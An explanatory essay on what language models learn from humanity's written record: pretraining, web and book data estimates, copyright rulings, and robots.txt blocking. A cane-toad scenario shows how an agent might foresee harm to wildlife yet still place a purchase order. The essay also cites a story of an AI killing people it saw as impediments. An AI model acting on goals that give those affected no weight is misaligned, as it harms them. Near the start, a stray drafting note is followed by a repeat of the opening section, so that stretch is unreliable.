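# What AI systems take from humanity's written knowledge, and whether it gives them an understanding of consequences

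## The claim and the steps it depends on

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large share of the text people have put into books and onto the internet. It can answer questions about medicine, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks without supervision. Many people find this reassuring, reasoning that a capable AI will have read nearly everything, so it will know what its actions are likely to cause, and will therefore act sensibly. This reasoning combines several separate claims about archives, machine learning and motives, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

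### How developers make a language model

The model learns from its training corpus, a body of text that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Software splits this text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word each. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare words are usually split into several.

The model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which in a large model are billions of adjustable numbers. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

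Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The training program runs a passage through the network, looks up which token really came next, and computes an error:

error = −ln(probability the network gave to the token that came next)

Suppose a passage begins "the sugar growers released cane" and continues with "toads". If the network gave "toads" a probability of 0.01, the error is about 4.6. At 0.5, it is about 0.7. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Facts get into the parameters only because they help to predict sentences. The error measures only how well the model predicts the text, so a newspaper's mistaken forecast trains the model in the same way as a correct one. After training, the model keeps its parameters but not the corpus, and how much of the text the parameters retain has to be measured.

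A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions. In post-training, developers adjust the model's parameters further using examples of good answers, ratings of its output, and rewards for success at tasks such as writing code that passes its tests. This stage shapes how the model answers and acts, including which considerations it gives weight to.

A model on its own only turns text into more text. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a search engine or a purchasing account, and placed in a loop. The model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input before it writes the next command. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observed that a system without goals might do almost the same mental work as a goal-directed one, but would need a person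 to look at the objective and decide what to ask for. An agent automates that person's part, which also removes someone who might have noticed that the plan was bad.

### Pinker's argument

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He was responding to thought experiments in which an AI obeys an instruction too literally. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and in another, an AI told to make paper clips converts all the matter it can reach, including people. In an extract from the book, Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, Pinker called such stories self-refuting. He argued that they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but wreaks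 havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". For Pinker, the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He thought the same of the ability to work out what a speaker means from the context.

I think is out of place in a reference work, but the point about context has aged well.

That last line is a drafting error. The complete section below replaces everything above.

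## The claim and the steps it depends on

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large share of what people have put into books and onto the internet. It can answer questions about medicine, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks without supervision. Many people conclude that a capable AI will act sensibly, because it will have read nearly everything and will therefore know what its actions are likely to cause. This reasoning combines separate claims about archives, machine learning and motives, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

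### How developers make a language model

The model learns from a training corpus, a body of text that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Software splits this text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several.

The model is a neural network, a very long calculation. It takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a large model. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

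Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The training program runs a passage through the network, looks up which token really came next, and computes an error:

error = −ln(probability the network gave to the token that came next)

If a passage begins "the sugar growers released cane" and continues with "toads", a model that gave "toads" a probability of 0.01 has an error of about 4.6, and one that gave it 0.5 has an error of about 0.7. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Facts get into the parameters only because they help to predict sentences. The error measures only how well the model predicts the text, so a newspaper's mistaken forecast trains the model in the same way as a correct one. After training, the model keeps its parameters but not the corpus, and how much of the text survives in them has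 to be measured.

After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers adjust the model's parameters further using examples of good answers, ratings of its output, and rewards for success at tasks such as writing code that passes tests. This stage shapes how the model answers and acts, including which considerations influence its choices.

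A model on its own only turns text into more text. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a search engine or a purchasing account, and placed in a loop. The model writes a command, other software carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observed that a non-agentic system might do almost the same mental work as a goal-directed one, but would need a person to look at the objective and decide what to ask for. An agent automates that person's part, which also removes someone who might have noticed that the plan was bad.

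### Pinker's argument

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave the argument a well-known form in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He was answering thought experiments in which an AI obeys an instruction too literally. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to make paper clips converts all the matter it can reach, including people. In an extract from the book, Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, Pinker called such stories self-refuting. They require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker held that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget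 to install. He thought the same of the ability to work out from context what a speaker means.

Pinker's point about context has held up. When he wrote, a photo-captioning program could label an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. Current language models handle ordinary requests far better than that because they have learned from an enormous amount of human speech and writing. Pinker's argument is strongest when it includes this fact. In that form, the argument is that any system able to do great harm must know a great deal about how the world works, and a system that learned this from human writing has also learned about human mistakes and what people say they want. It would therefore foresee that an action would flood a town, and recognise that nobody had asked for that.

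Pinker himself does not go so far. "Devouring the information on the internet will not confer omniscience", he wrote in the same extract, because people gain knowledge by forming explanations and testing them against reality. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he added that the pace of events in the physical world limits how fast any system can learn this way.

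Pinker also separates intelligence from motivation: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He means this as reassurance, since an intelligent machine need not want power. But by the same reasoning, it need not want anyone's welfare unless its makers have made sure it does. An ability to balance conflicting goals protects wildlife only if wildlife is already among the goals. Pinker's answer is that engineers design technology to satisfy many conditions and test it before use. Whether that is true depends on the engineers, not on what the machine has read.

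The dispute continues. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, above all the paper-clip machine. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance of human extinction through AI at one in five or higher. According to a Chinese news report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist"), Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, and he takes the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously.

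Alexander strongly criticized that underestimate in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In 2022 the two had argued over whether larger models would get past failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 then did it easily. This is a fair criticism of low expectations about what a model can learn from text, but it has little bearing on what a model will do with what it learns. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a more relevant case, a scenario co-written by Alexander in which an AI kills nearly everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment". The story may seem far-fetched, but the AI in it has not misunderstood anything, so the charge of brilliance combined with imbecility does not apply.

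### Six steps, and four meanings of "knowledge"

Written out in full, the argument from reading to sensible action has six steps.

1. **Obtaining.** The relevant text exists, and developers or the running system can get it.
2. **Storing.** Training leaves the content of that text in the parameters, in a form the model can recall.
3. **Looking up.** The running system can find whatever training did not store.
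4. **Predicting.** From stored and retrieved material, the system can work out what a particular action would cause.
5. **Caring.** Those results count in the system's choice, roughly as they would for the people affected.
6. **Acting.** What the system does follows from what it knows and gives weight to, through to the end of the task.

Storing and looking up can each make up for a failure of the other, since a search may supply a fact that the parameters lack. The other four steps have no backup. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step works nine times in ten and that failures are independent. Storing and looking up then fail together only once in a hundred, and the whole argument holds with probability 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent. Even with six quite reliable steps, an agent would therefore lack the promised protection in roughly one decision out of three.

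The word "knowledge" can mean having a text, recalling a fact, predicting an outcome or judging what to do, which makes the gaps between them easy to miss. A library holds texts without recalling anything in them. Someone who remembers the year of a disaster may not know how to prevent the next one. Two ecologists can agree on exactly what a new predator would do to the local lizards and still disagree about whether to release it. Someone who says an AI "would know better" because "it has read everything" is drawing a conclusion about judgement from a claim about having texts.

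### A worked example: the cane toad

In the early 1930s, beetles were damaging sugar cane in Queensland, Australia, where their grubs fed on the roots. Growers elsewhere had tried a large American toad against similar pests. In 1932 Raquel Dexter presented a paper on its use to a congress of sugar technologists in Puerto Rico, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*. At a conference in Puerto Rico that year, Arthur Bell of Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations heard of the toad's apparent success, and he reported on it at home, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*. In June 1935 his colleague Reginald Mungomery caught 102 toads in Hawaii. All but one survived the journey, and their offspring were released into the cane fields.

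The scheme to bring cane toads to Australia had a published paper behind it, international peer review, and the support of Australia's main scientific body, the Queensland premier and the prime minister. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* calls it a fatal flaw that the toads stayed on the ground while the adult beetles they were supposed to eat could fly. *A famous failure*, by Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, found that sugar production did not rise significantly afterwards, possibly because the toads ate some of the beetles' native predators. Shine's review of the research, *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) in Australia*, concluded that the main harm to wildlife came when Australian animals that eat frogs ate the toads and died of the poison.

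Suppose a sugar cooperative in another country today gives an agent a search tool, an email account and a budget, and tells it to end a beetle outbreak cheaply. A breeder offers an insect-eating animal that isn't native to the region. The history of the toad should make the agent stop and check.

Whether it can do so depends first on what people had written by the time of training. Someone who had read everything in print in 1935 would have found much praise for the toad, including a newspaper claim that it would be very effective against the greyback beetle (reproduced in the State Library of Queensland's *Toad army lands*). The only public opponent was Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, who warned that toads "may become as great a pest as the rabbit". Eminent colleagues rebuked him for it. Nobody involved understood the danger of the toad's poison to native animals, and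 the first survey of the damage appeared in 1975. Even a complete written record can therefore lack a crucial fact. An agent confined to the early sources would probably recommend the toad, and could cite a paper in support.

The later literature now exists, and the story is famous enough that a large model will very likely recall its outline. It is less likely to recall the sugar yields, because far fewer documents mention them than mention the plague of toads. A model that had stored only the outline might assume that the toads at least controlled the beetles. It would then present the growers with a trade-off between sugar and wildlife, when in Queensland the toads harmed wildlife without controlling the beetles.

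A search could correct this if the agent looks for the right paper and can access it. But a query about successful biological control leads just as easily to the *Cactoblastis* moth, which Australia used with great success against prickly pear in the 1920s. The cooperative's own notes on its beetles may exist only on paper. And a model with a confident false memory has little reason to search.

Even if the agent finds every relevant document, it still has to predict what the proposed animal will do, and that animal is neither a toad nor a moth. Which precedent fits depends on whether the animal can reach the pest, what else it will eat and what will eat it, in a place where nobody has ever released one. If the agent gets this wrong, its forecast will still be fluent and well referenced. Specialists who had the literature and living toads to study found such predictions hard. In *Unwelcome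 and unpredictable*, Shine and Phillips count failed attempts to predict the toads' spread and impact among the failures of science in the affair.

A correct forecast may not help either. The agent might foresee that the local predators will die, while its instructions mention only beetles and cost. If training has given those predators no weight, their deaths won't affect its decision, and it will send the order. The general claim, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a mind that would "know, but not care", whereas Grace thinks that systems trained on human examples may end up with values close to human ones.

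Finally, an agent can have the forecast and the right priorities and still order the predator. The underlying model may advise against releasing an untested predator when asked in conversation, and bring up the cane toad unprompted. The same model may fill in the order form when it is forty commands into a purchasing task, with a deadline and the breeder's invoice in its input, because that is the next step. People can make much the same mistake. Queensland's scientists had made observations that were relevant to the toad's prospects, and according to The Conversation, the information was available in 1935 but the toad's backers ignored it.

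## How much has been written, and how much developers can obtain

Nobody has counted everything that people have written, and much of it was never published. But researchers have estimated the size of the part that AI developers use most, the public text of the web. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, produced the best-known estimate: about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

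### Counting the web

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they reworked in 2024, began with the pages that search engines can find. They assumed that this "indexed web" is about as large as Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages. For the length of a page they turned to Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training corpora derive. An average page there holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text once the formatting code is gone, and a token takes up about four bytes. The calculation is then

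tokens on the indexed web = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token

These inputs give about 440 trillion tokens. The researchers' simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives a median of 510 trillion. Their interval is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because the index might contain anything from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages.

Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues drew on experiments in which other teams filtered web text more and more strictly and compared the resulting models. They concluded that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They then raised their estimate because developers can train a model on the same text several times. Each repetition helps less than the one before, but in their 2024 summary they say that repetition multiplies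 the effective stock by two to five. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples the effective stock, 510 trillion becomes 306 trillion, close to the published figure.

On these numbers, the 300 trillion figure represents about 100 trillion distinct tokens, each counted three times. Counting repeats makes sense for estimating how long developers can keep enlarging their training runs. The smaller number is a better guide to how much a model could learn about the world, because repeated text contains no new facts.

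"Quality" also has a narrow meaning in this work. One body of text is better than another if a model trained on it performs better than a model trained on the same amount of the other. A parish register might not improve a model's test scores even if it is the only record of who lived in a village.

### When the public text might run out

In 2024 the largest known training corpora held somewhat over 10 trillion tokens, and corpora had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would grow 33-fold in four years, to about 330 trillion in 2028.

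Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection, based on computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, and the most efficient use of a fixed budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of C operations therefore calls for this much text:

training tokens = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

The researchers expected the largest training run to reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028. The formula gives about 400 trillion tokens for a run of that size, so both projections reach the size of the stock in about the same year. Their 80 per cent interval for when the stock would be fully used ran from 2026 to 2032. Many developers "overtrain" a smaller model, giving it more text than the formula recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Moderate overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027, and extreme overtraining to 2025.

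This forecast dates from June 2024. In 2022 the same group wrongly expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They had assumed that about half of a good corpus must come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, so the group raised its estimate fivefold, before any allowance for repetition.

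Epoch AI has since moved the date slightly earlier. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, judged that public text "plausibly could be exhausted before 2027". Epoch did not expect training to stop, because developers can also use images, video and synthetic data, which is text generated by models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower stock, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and describes training corpora as approaching that limit. Epoch gave the same figure before it revised its view of web pages. The figure is now hard to treat as a ceiling, because some developers have already exceeded it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, although a sizeable part of such corpora is code and mathematics.

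Other recent papers treat the shortage as settled. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) says computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) says computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. Both papers propose ways to get more out of limited text, and the first cites Epoch's original paper for its projection, so their agreement with Epoch adds little independent support.

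Elon Musk has gone further, claiming in a livestream that AI training had used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", as TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reported. No corpus of disclosed size comes near that. Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens are less than a fifth of the distinct usable text in Epoch's estimate and under 4 per cent of the indexed web. Developers of the most capable models often keep the size of their corpora secret, so some may have used far more. If Epoch's forecast is right, one of them will train on nearly all the good text on the public web around 2028, though still not on all the text in books.

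### How much of it is books

In 2010 Google was trying to scan every book in the world and wanted to know how many there were. *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*, by Google engineer Taycher (2010), put the number at 129,864,880. Google had collected catalogue records from more than 150 libraries, national catalogues and booksellers. According to the company's account, quoted in beSpacific's *Google Algorithm Estimates Number of World's Books to be Around 129,864,880*, there were close to a billion records, and a first removal of duplicates left about 600 million. Software then grouped the remaining records that described the same book, since a single programming manual could have 96 records from 46 providers.

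The total is a count of editions rather than works. According to History of Information, Google counted a hardcover and a paperback of the same text as two books, but counted several pamphlets that a library had bound together as one book.

If an average book has 100,000 words, 130 million books contain 13 trillion words, or about 17 trillion tokens. The average is a guess. Many books are much shorter, and separate editions repeat each other, so the 2010 count may well contain half as much distinct text. Books published in the sixteen years since then add to the total. The order of magnitude is still clear enough to compare with the other figures.

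| Body of text | Trillion tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Private social media platforms | about 1,000 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Private messaging apps | about 1,000 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Indexed web, before filtering | 510 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Usable public text, with repetition | about 300 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Common Crawl, before filtering | 130 | Villalobos and colleagues |
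| Qwen2.5's training corpus | 18 | *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* |
| All books in Google's 2010 count | about 17 | the estimate above |

All the books in the count would together be about 3 per cent of the size of the indexed web, or roughly the size of one present-day training corpus. A developer can therefore assemble a corpus as large as all the world's books while including hardly any of them.

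The 3 per cent is a share of text, not of knowledge. Thousands of web pages may repeat one news story, while a monograph on the beetles of one island may contain information found nowhere else. This is compatible with Epoch's finding that filtered web pages train a model as well as books do, because test scores depend mostly on language skills and widely repeated facts. A missing monograph would barely change them.

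### Paper, small languages and private records

Documents that exist only on paper are the clearest gap. The National Archives of India holds 340 million pages. By 20 April 2026 it had put about 201.5 million of them online, or 59 per cent, according to ThePrint's *National Archives of India digitises 20 crore pages* (2026; a crore is ten million). The archive began digitising in 1990 but finished only two million pages in the first three decades. In 2024 it set up 75 scanners, trained hundreds of young people to run them and planned to scan about 300 million pages in two years. About 45 million of the archive's pages are fragile.

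At 300 words a page, the missing 140 million pages would come to about 56 billion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of Qwen2.5's corpus. They would add little volume, but government archives hold the reasons officials gave for decisions and the reports they later received about the results. An AI would need this material to learn what such decisions lead to.

A scan is also just a picture of a page. Before a model can train on it as text, software has to recognise the letters, and much of that software misreads old print. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) gives a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which the last letter of "Emerald City" has become a 4. While building a language model from texts published before 1931, Levine and colleagues trained models on two versions of the same texts, one transcribed by people and one produced by conventional character recognition.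 For a given amount of computing, the machine-made version gave 30 per cent of the learning efficiency of the human one, averaged over 63 tests. Simple cleaning, in which a program finds and repairs typical errors, raised this to about 70 per cent.

Newer recognition systems, built on models that can interpret images, make fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts into old documents. This is arguably worse for a historical record than a garbled word, because a reader can see that "Cit4" is wrong but has no reason to doubt a fluent sentence. These documents were printed in English, and handwritten ledgers in a less common script are probably harder, so a count of digitised pages overstates how much of an archive a model can use.

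The texts had to be old partly for legal reasons. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired for works up to that date. They think they can gather well over a trillion tokens of such material. Raquel Dexter's paper on cane toads, presented in 1932, is slightly too recent to include.

The web also has much less content in some languages than in others. English makes up nearly half of all web content, Spanish 6 per cent, Japanese 5 per cent and Chinese only 1.3 per cent, according to figures from the tracking firm W3Techs reported in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). Similarly, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 50.5 per cent of the million most-visited websites are mainly in English.

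The Chinese figure understates how much Chinese speakers write, partly because large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin keep their users' posts from outside developers. The Chinese government treats the shortage of available text as a strategic problem, and in June 2026 its National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields including healthcare, energy and agriculture. Languages with few speakers online have little typed text for a government plan to release.

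Developers' choices add to the imbalance. Meta gave about 8 per cent of Llama 3's corpus to multilingual text, roughly 1.2 trillion tokens across all those languages. A Queensland farmer's experience with an introduced species has a fair chance of appearing in such a corpus, much higher than an Indonesian farmer's.

The largest bodies of text are private. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each contain on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Training on people's messages would gravely violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also of lower quality, and competing companies hold different parts of it. The researchers calculated that even if one developer could use all of it, training text would run out only about a year and a half later, because corpora are growing so fast.

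None of these figures covers the internal records of companies, hospitals, armies and intelligence agencies, and outsiders cannot estimate how large those records are. They often contain the fullest descriptions of failed drug projects, near-accidents at chemical plants and military plans that went wrong. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes this kind of missing coverage from a shortage of text. It gives the example of a company that has many finished financial models in spreadsheets but no record of how experts built them, a gap that more finished spreadsheets would not fill.

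### How Anthropic obtained its books

Most books are available to the public, but not on the open web. To train on them, a developer has to get copies and then withstand the lawsuits. The best-documented case is that of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because a court released thousands of pages of its internal papers.

Anthropic began by collecting pirated books. According to a court filing described in Saueurs's *Project Panama*, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded books in June 2021 from LibGen, a "shadow library" that distributes copies without permission. The following year he sent colleagues a link to another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror, with the comment "just in time!!!"

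In early 2024 Anthropic began buying paper books instead. An internal document called the plan an effort "to destructively scan all the books in the world" and added that the company did not want this known. Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had helped create Google's book-scanning project. The Washington Post article excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026) reports that within about a year the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, often in batches of tens of thousands from second-hand dealers. A contractor cut off the spines with a hydraulic machine, scanned the loose pages and sent the paper for recycling.

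Anthropic's reasons were more about style than facts. Its executives wanted Claude to learn "how to write well" rather than imitate low-quality internet writing. They also wanted text that was not AI-generated, since models trained on other models' output can deteriorate.

The project covered a small part of the books that exist. Even if "millions" meant ten million, that would be less than 8 per cent of the 130 million books Google counted in 2010. Money was probably not the main obstacle. Tens of millions of dollars for millions of books suggests around ten dollars each, and at that price one copy of all 130 million would cost about $1.3 billion. But many of those titles survive in only a few libraries, which are unlikely to give up their last copies to have the spines cut off.

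### What the courts have decided

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. The case depended on fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some uses of protected work without permission. A judge looks at four factors: why someone copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it they copied, and whether the copying hurts the market for the original.

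In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, and so was scanning print books the company had bought. He did not excuse the pirated copies and ordered a trial over them. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026), which the newspaper's automated newsroom compiled from court papers, puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers only Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025 and does not cover what the models produce.

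The legal result therefore depended on how Anthropic obtained a book, even though the text was the same. Anthropic paid about $3,000 for a pirated copy and perhaps $10 for a second-hand one. Under Alsup's ruling, copyright does not stop a developer from training a model on a book it can buy. But Alsup is one district judge, and other courts need not follow him.

Two days later a second California judge, Vince Chhabria, reached a similar result with visible reluctance in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama models. He ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama's output would flood the market for their books, and he rejected the argument that Meta owed them for lost licensing income. But he limited the decision to those thirteen authors and wrote that such copying will often be illegal, so companies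 will generally have to pay copyright holders.

In the first decision from a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit ruled against the developer in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. ROSS had trained an AI search tool for lawyers on 2,243 headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Headnotes are editors' short summaries of the points of law in a judgment.

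The court held that this was not fair use, for reasons set out in a legal analysis on Mondaq. ROSS's purpose was commercial and close to Westlaw's own, since both used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law. ROSS copied whole headnotes. It also harmed the market for legal research and a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Only the factual nature of the headnotes counted in ROSS's favour, and it counted slightly.

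ROSS's tool returned passages from existing judgments. The judges pointed out that it could not write anything, and they expressly distinguished it from generative models. Their treatment of licensing may still matter in later cases, because they counted lost licensing income as a harm, which Chhabria had refused to do.

The case also shows the difference between information and a particular wording of it. ROSS argued that it had to copy the headnotes to reach the law behind them, which nobody owns. The court disagreed because the judgments were available and the headnotes only made it easier to write training material. A developer that loses such a case can't use the editors' summaries, but it can still learn the law from the judgments, at greater expense.

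The largest pending case combines lawsuits by news publishers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use. Three days earlier the US Justice Department had filed a statement in the case that, according to the Third Circuit, relied on *Bartz* to argue that training serves a new purpose. The Rio Times found no ruling by 5 November. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that some training will qualify as fair use and some will not, and that using pirated copies to make competing works is unlikely to qualify. For most copyrighted text, it is still undecided in the United States whether developers may train on it without permission.

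In the European Union, by contrast, developers may mine any text to which they have lawful access, unless the rightholder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Publishers usually make the reservation in a line of a small text file on their websites.

### How websites refuse crawlers

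The file is called robots.txt and dates from 1994, when website owners wanted to control the programs that collected their pages for search engines. Such programs, known as crawlers, go from link to link and copy what they find. A crawler is supposed to look for robots.txt before it collects anything else. Two lines are enough to turn away GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training text for OpenAI:

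```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second stands for the whole site. A crawler can ignore the file and download the pages anyway. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the instructions, though others do not always obey them. Some websites also use active blocking, in which the server refuses to send the page.

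Refusals are more common among the most popular websites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6 per cent of the million most-visited sites completely blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, and 9.5 per cent blocked Common Crawl. Among the top thousand, 25.2 per cent blocked GPTBot.

Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites in five EU countries in October 2026 and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Lawenda also cites an earlier audit by Longpre and colleagues of the websites in three training corpora, which found restrictive rules on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample. Counting websites therefore understates how much text the restrictions affect.

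The same study shows that many sites were never in the archive. Lawenda took a random sample of 10,000 addresses from the Slovak registry, of which 7,787 worked. Only 2,254 of the 10,000 were on Common Crawl's recent list, so at least 70 per cent of the working sites were missing from it. Many of the missing sites may be small. Only 4.3 per cent of the working sites had opted out of AI training, so most of the missing sites had not refused AI crawlers.

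News sites differ from the rest of the web in how they treat AI crawlers, and reputable ones block them far more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses the accuracy of news outlets. Among the sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The average reputable site named 15.5 AI crawlers in its file, and the average misinformation site named fewer than one. The share of reputable sites barring at least one crawler had been 23 per cent in September 2023, so most of the rise to 60 per cent took less than two years.

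Popularity explains at most part of the gap. A more likely reason is that reputable publishers spend money on reporting and hope to sell it, while a site that exists to spread a political message has little reason to block crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde*, *Bild* and several other papers, which had licensing agreements with OpenAI, admitted its crawlers while refusing others. So the news a model can learn from depends partly on which contracts its developer has signed.

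Elsewhere on the web, whether a site blocks training crawlers may have nothing to do with its owner's wishes. Lawenda traced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 per cent of the Slovak ones to default settings, mostly those of one dominant platform. An online shop may block the crawlers because its software provider set that default, while a local naturalists' society with twenty years of field notes stays open because none of its members know about robots.txt.

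### Does blocking keep out knowledge or only wording?

If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, OpenAI loses the text of the newspaper's articles but can still get the facts in them if someone else reports those facts on a page that GPTBot can reach.

Developers are more likely to be able to obtain a fact if several outlets reported it, as a rough calculation shows. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4 per cent of news outlets with high factual accuracy blocked OpenAI's crawler. Suppose that each outlet decides independently and that developers have no licences or other sources. A fact reported by only one of these outlets then has a 55 per cent chance of being out of reach. If five outlets reported it, the chance that all five block the crawler is 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. With ten outlets it is about 0.3 per cent. The real chance could be higher, because several outlets may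 belong to one company with one policy, or lower, because encyclopaedias, government pages and blogs repeat much of what newspapers print.

On this reasoning, blocking would hardly affect coverage of well-known events, but a local paper's investigation of a polluted river could disappear from training data. The available measurements are consistent with this but don't prove it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a large English training corpus drawn from Common Crawl. The share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from an already small 0.46 per cent to 0.26 per cent, while the share of strongly partisan material rose. The web itself also changed in those five years, so blocking may not be the only cause.

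To check whether FineWeb had become less educational, the researchers also scored 10,000 passages from each release with a model trained to recognise good teaching material. The share of text above the threshold rose from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since then. This is evidence against the fear that blocking is removing useful content from training corpora. It is weaker evidence about particular facts, because a clear explanation of photosynthesis scores well in every release, and the score would not drop if the only report on a failed pesticide trial went missing.

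Barring a crawler affects new writing more than old. By August 2025, websites had barred Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20 per cent of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb's educational subset, but the older copies are still in the dataset. A model may therefore be trained on much of what a website published about 2019 and nothing it published about 2026.

The imbalance between reliable and unreliable news can do harm even when no fact is missing. Suppose a rumour about a vaccine appears on fifty open sites and twenty newspapers publish a correction, but eleven of them block the crawler. The corpus still contains nine copies of the correction, but it has more than five copies of the rumour for each one, compared with two and a half on the web. Because a model is pretrained to predict whatever text it receives, this change in proportion can affect what it learns,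 unless its developer filters the sources.

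## How training turns text into stored knowledge

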